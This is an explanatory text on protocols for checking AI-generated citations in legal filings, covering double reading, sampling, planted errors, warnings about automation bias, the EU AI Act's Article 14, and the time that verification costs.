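Two readers will together miss more wrong citations if they share assumptions. Suppose each reader misses 30% of wrong citations, and 15% look sound to both, perhaps because both trust a polished quotation from a well-known judge. Each reader then misses about 17.6% of the remaining 85%. If they miss those independently, together they miss 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176², or about 17.6% of all wrong citations, nearly twice the 9% that fully independent readers would miss. If the second reader sees the first reader's verdicts and accepts them all, the pair misses the full 30%.

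An older experiment suggests that adding a person may not help. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task with automated aids. Crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction or miss a problem that the aid had not reported. However, the crew members worked together, whereas the protocol keeps the readers apart. In breast screening, which is a closer comparison, many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and research has generally found that this detects somewhat more cancers than a single reading.

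In law, the support for this step is the argument that readers who differ can catch each other's mistakes, plus some data on how often trained readers differ. Verma's three analysts all agreed on nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. Those samples are tiny, but the results fit the larger comparison in the Stanford study of commercial tools, in which two gradings differed on about one answer in seven.

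Two independent readers also produce more false alarms than one. If each reader wrongly rejects 5% of sound citations and one rejection is enough to stop the filing, together they will wrongly reject 9.75% of them. In a brief with 38 sound citations, that means about 3.7 false alarms, compared with 1.9 for a single reader. In the example, the second reader doubts *Alder* because its landlord had sent no list at all. She and the first reader reread the opinion and find that the court stated the rule for late lists as well. Only the disputed citation needs this discussion, so the extra time is probably worth it.

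Judge Wingate's new procedure in Mississippi also includes an independent second reader, but he did not say whether that clerk sees the first clerk's conclusions. A firm that wants two separate readings has to hide the first reader's conclusions from the second, for example by keeping them in another file.

### Stopping the filing, and why a sample is not enough

In the last step, the reviewer records who opened each source, the date, the page, and what the source held. A partner can then see whether anyone did the checks. Sullivan & Cromwell's letter did not establish this for the firm's filing. The experiments described so far did not test such records. A dishonest or hurried reviewer could fill one in without reading the sources, although writing a plausible holding for every case takes more effort than ticking a box.

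A reviewer who rejects a citation should not have to correct it. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each one they rejected. Sending rejected citations back to the drafter removes part of that burden, though a reviewer may still hesitate to give a colleague more work close to a deadline.

A reviewer who responds to pressure by checking only a sample of the citations can easily miss the wrong ones. Suppose 2 of a brief's 40 citations are wrong and she checks 10 at random. The chance that she misses both is (30/40) × (29/39), or about 56%, so she has about a 44% chance of finding at least one. Her chance of finding both is about 6%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would have to check 31.

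*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' duties when they use AI, lists partial checking as an option when a full check takes a lot of time or money. The lawyer verifies what she can, accepts the remaining risk and certifies the work, though she may still be liable. This can be reasonable for an internal memo, but it is poorly suited to citations in a filing, because she can check each of them. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) makes a similar argument about research papers. Its advice, which is not an experimental result, is to check every reference from a general-purpose model individually, because such models invent so many, and to check less when a tool is more reliable.

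Sampling is useful for auditing a firm's review process. If a firm files 50 briefs with 40 citations each and someone rechecks 10 per brief, the audit covers 500 citations. If 5% of the citations in the finished briefs are wrong, the audit should find about 25 errors and estimate the error rate to within roughly two percentage points. The firm would learn that its reviews are failing, but not which of the 1,500 unsampled citations are wrong.

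### Planted errors

An audit like this counts the errors that remain in finished work. To measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, a firm can plant errors in the review list.

Airport software similarly adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was fake. This measures performance and also makes targets less rare, which matters because people miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) reports that, in laboratory searches of simulated baggage, short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay accurate when targets became rare again.

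Another experiment suggests that feedback helps with AI too. According to Scientific American, researchers at the Wharton School gave people feedback on each item and paid them for correct answers. Both measures reduced deference to a faulty AI, but neither eliminated it.

Suppose a firm plants two errors in each of 25 review lists and a reviewer catches 40 of the 50. Her measured recall is 80%, but her true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The firm should plant every kind of error in the example, including omitted authority, or reviewers may learn to look only for invented cases. It must also keep the planted errors out of the brief. Someone should put them in a copy of the list and remove them after the review, because any left behind would be the kind of error the protocol is supposed to stop.

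The evidence for planting errors comes from studies of X-ray images and general tasks, so the benefit for legal reviewers is a guess. Planting errors is still the most direct way for a firm to test whether the other steps work for its own staff.

### What warnings change

Warnings take much less effort than any of these steps. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. Scientific American reports that the warned students checked the source summaries significantly more often, but few students checked the mathematics, and the warning had no significant effect on whether they did.

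Some participants said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit had reduced how much they checked. Chi Vu, a co-author, told the magazine that competing pressures and trust had "overridden" the message. In law, people might believe a warning about invented cases and still trust an AI assistant's account of what a real case holds. This seems likely because press coverage has focused on invented cases, but the study did not test it. People who check more often also don't necessarily catch more errors.

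A more general warning may do less. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. When people were warned in advance that AI text can be misleading, they trusted such text less in general, but the warning did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular misleading article on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer had no effect. These results fit the case of a lawyer who accepts that AI invents citations but still files an invented one.

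Training about automation bias has also had mixed results. In the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training led people to follow fewer wrong instructions from the automated aid, but they still missed as many problems that the aid had not reported. If the same is true in law, training might help reviewers reject a bad citation without helping them find a missing case.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. Respondents disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes and responded better to guidance to check the results. About three-quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they checked at least some of the time. People may overstate how often they check, and the survey didn't measure whether the guidance would change what they do.

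Coming across a fabricated citation may prompt reviewers to check more than a warning does. In a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often, according to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). But students who check more will also find more fabricated citations, so the checking may have come first. A firm could test this by planting fabricated citations for every reviewer to come across, then seeing whether they check more often afterward.

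### The duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The company that provides such a system must enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, to their knowledge, the first named in any EU law.

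The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law. A judge's drafting tool might therefore be on it, but a law firm's research assistant normally isn't, so an equivalent rule would have covered few of the lawyers in the American cases.

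The evidence on warnings suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The Boston University warning changed behaviour on one task but not on another, and disclaimers had no effect in the misinformation experiment. A court could warn its clerks about automation bias and see no change in how many wrong citations they approve.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the awareness duty for a related reason. It falls on the provider, but automation bias also depends on how the court or agency using the system arranges the work. A provider can't give clerks more time or tell a court to hide the first reader's verdicts. Article 26 does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

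Besides awareness, the same paragraph of Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it and override it. A provider could meet these requirements with measures that are better supported by evidence than a notice, such as linking each statement to the passage it is based on.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias occurred often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Planted errors could help, because the court knows the right verdict on each one and can compare how many its clerks approve with and without the AI's recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on human–AI interaction, and those standards could include this kind of test.

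### What the checking costs

Following the protocol may take more time than the AI saves. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes his conclusion that people have "grossly overestimated" that value. He is more tentative in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), where he calls the idea a hypothesis and says that AI can still be useful in some contexts.

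Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from a practitioner's point of view, objects that Yuvaraj has no time measurements and that lawyers have to verify everything anyway. The second point is partly right. A lawyer who does her own research also has to read the cases she cites, so reading 40 real cases isn't extra work created by AI. The extra work is looking for cases that don't exist, replacing citations that fail, and searching separately for contrary authority she might have come across in her own research. A reader's comment on the reply raised the first and last of these.

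Suppose AI saves eight hours of searching and drafting on a brief, the lookups and additional searches take two hours, and each failed citation takes an hour to replace. The lawyer saves time if fewer than six citations fail and loses time if more do. The net result depends on the tool's error rate and on how hard the errors are to repair, so the time saved and the time spent on review need not cancel out, contrary to Yuvaraj's hypothesis.

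Few studies have measured how long checking takes. In the Stanford experiment, reviewers worked faster with linked quotations, but all the sources were in one file. Zhao and colleagues timed a task closer to research. Their annotators took two to three hours to write answers to a batch of eight questions, about 15 to 23 minutes per question. Checking whether retrieved documents were relevant took more than an hour per question on average, although the researchers had expected checking to be faster than writing.

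That comparison makes checking look slower than it was, because the annotators checked the results of three search methods. If each method's results took about a third of the time, checking one set took a little over 20 minutes, roughly as long as writing an answer from scratch. The tasks also differed, and Zhao and colleagues say they did not run a controlled experiment. Their figures suggest that checking can use up the time saved, but don't show that it usually does.

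Zhao and colleagues also cite the trial by Choi and colleagues as evidence that legal AI tools may improve quality without increasing productivity. The trial found nearly the reverse, with large gains in speed and small, inconsistent gains in quality. A reader who wrote down the trial's finding before rereading the sentence that cites it would have noticed the mismatch.

Practising lawyers describe the same trade-off. *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 lawyers who work outside the courtroom on matters such as company purchases and contracts. They described checking facts against registries, contracts, client documents and case law, a task similar to citation checking but broader. Ten said that AI reduced the time and effort of drafting routine documents. But when it stated a rule or a fact with a citation, they had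 to trace the citation back to the original text, which some said could take longer than doing the check by hand. One said that AI misinformation often looks logical and well supported but turns out to have no original source.

Fifteen of the 18 lawyers said that legal accountability makes small AI errors much more serious. Fourteen worried about confidentiality, which also limits the protocol because lawyers may not be free to upload a client's documents to a checking tool. The interviews recorded what lawyers believe about their time but didn't measure it. Thirteen of the 18 had two years of experience or less, and the researchers recruited through personal contacts, so more senior lawyers might answer differently.

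Some of the features they asked for would make the protocol less work to follow. One wanted each fact to come with a dated screenshot and a link to the official registry, which would save much of the work of making the record in the last step. Another wanted credibility labels, such as 99% for information from an official website, to show where to look first. Such a label could mislead someone reviewing citations, because a link to *Calloway* on the court's own website would deserve a high score for its source even though the AI's statement about the case was wrong.

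When the full protocol takes more time than the AI saves, the lawyer can do without the tool or use it only for the parts of a task that she can check, rather than skip steps. *From Process to Evidence* lists both options. In the tenant's case, she could look up the deposit statute and its leading cases herself and ask the AI only to put the client's emails in date order.
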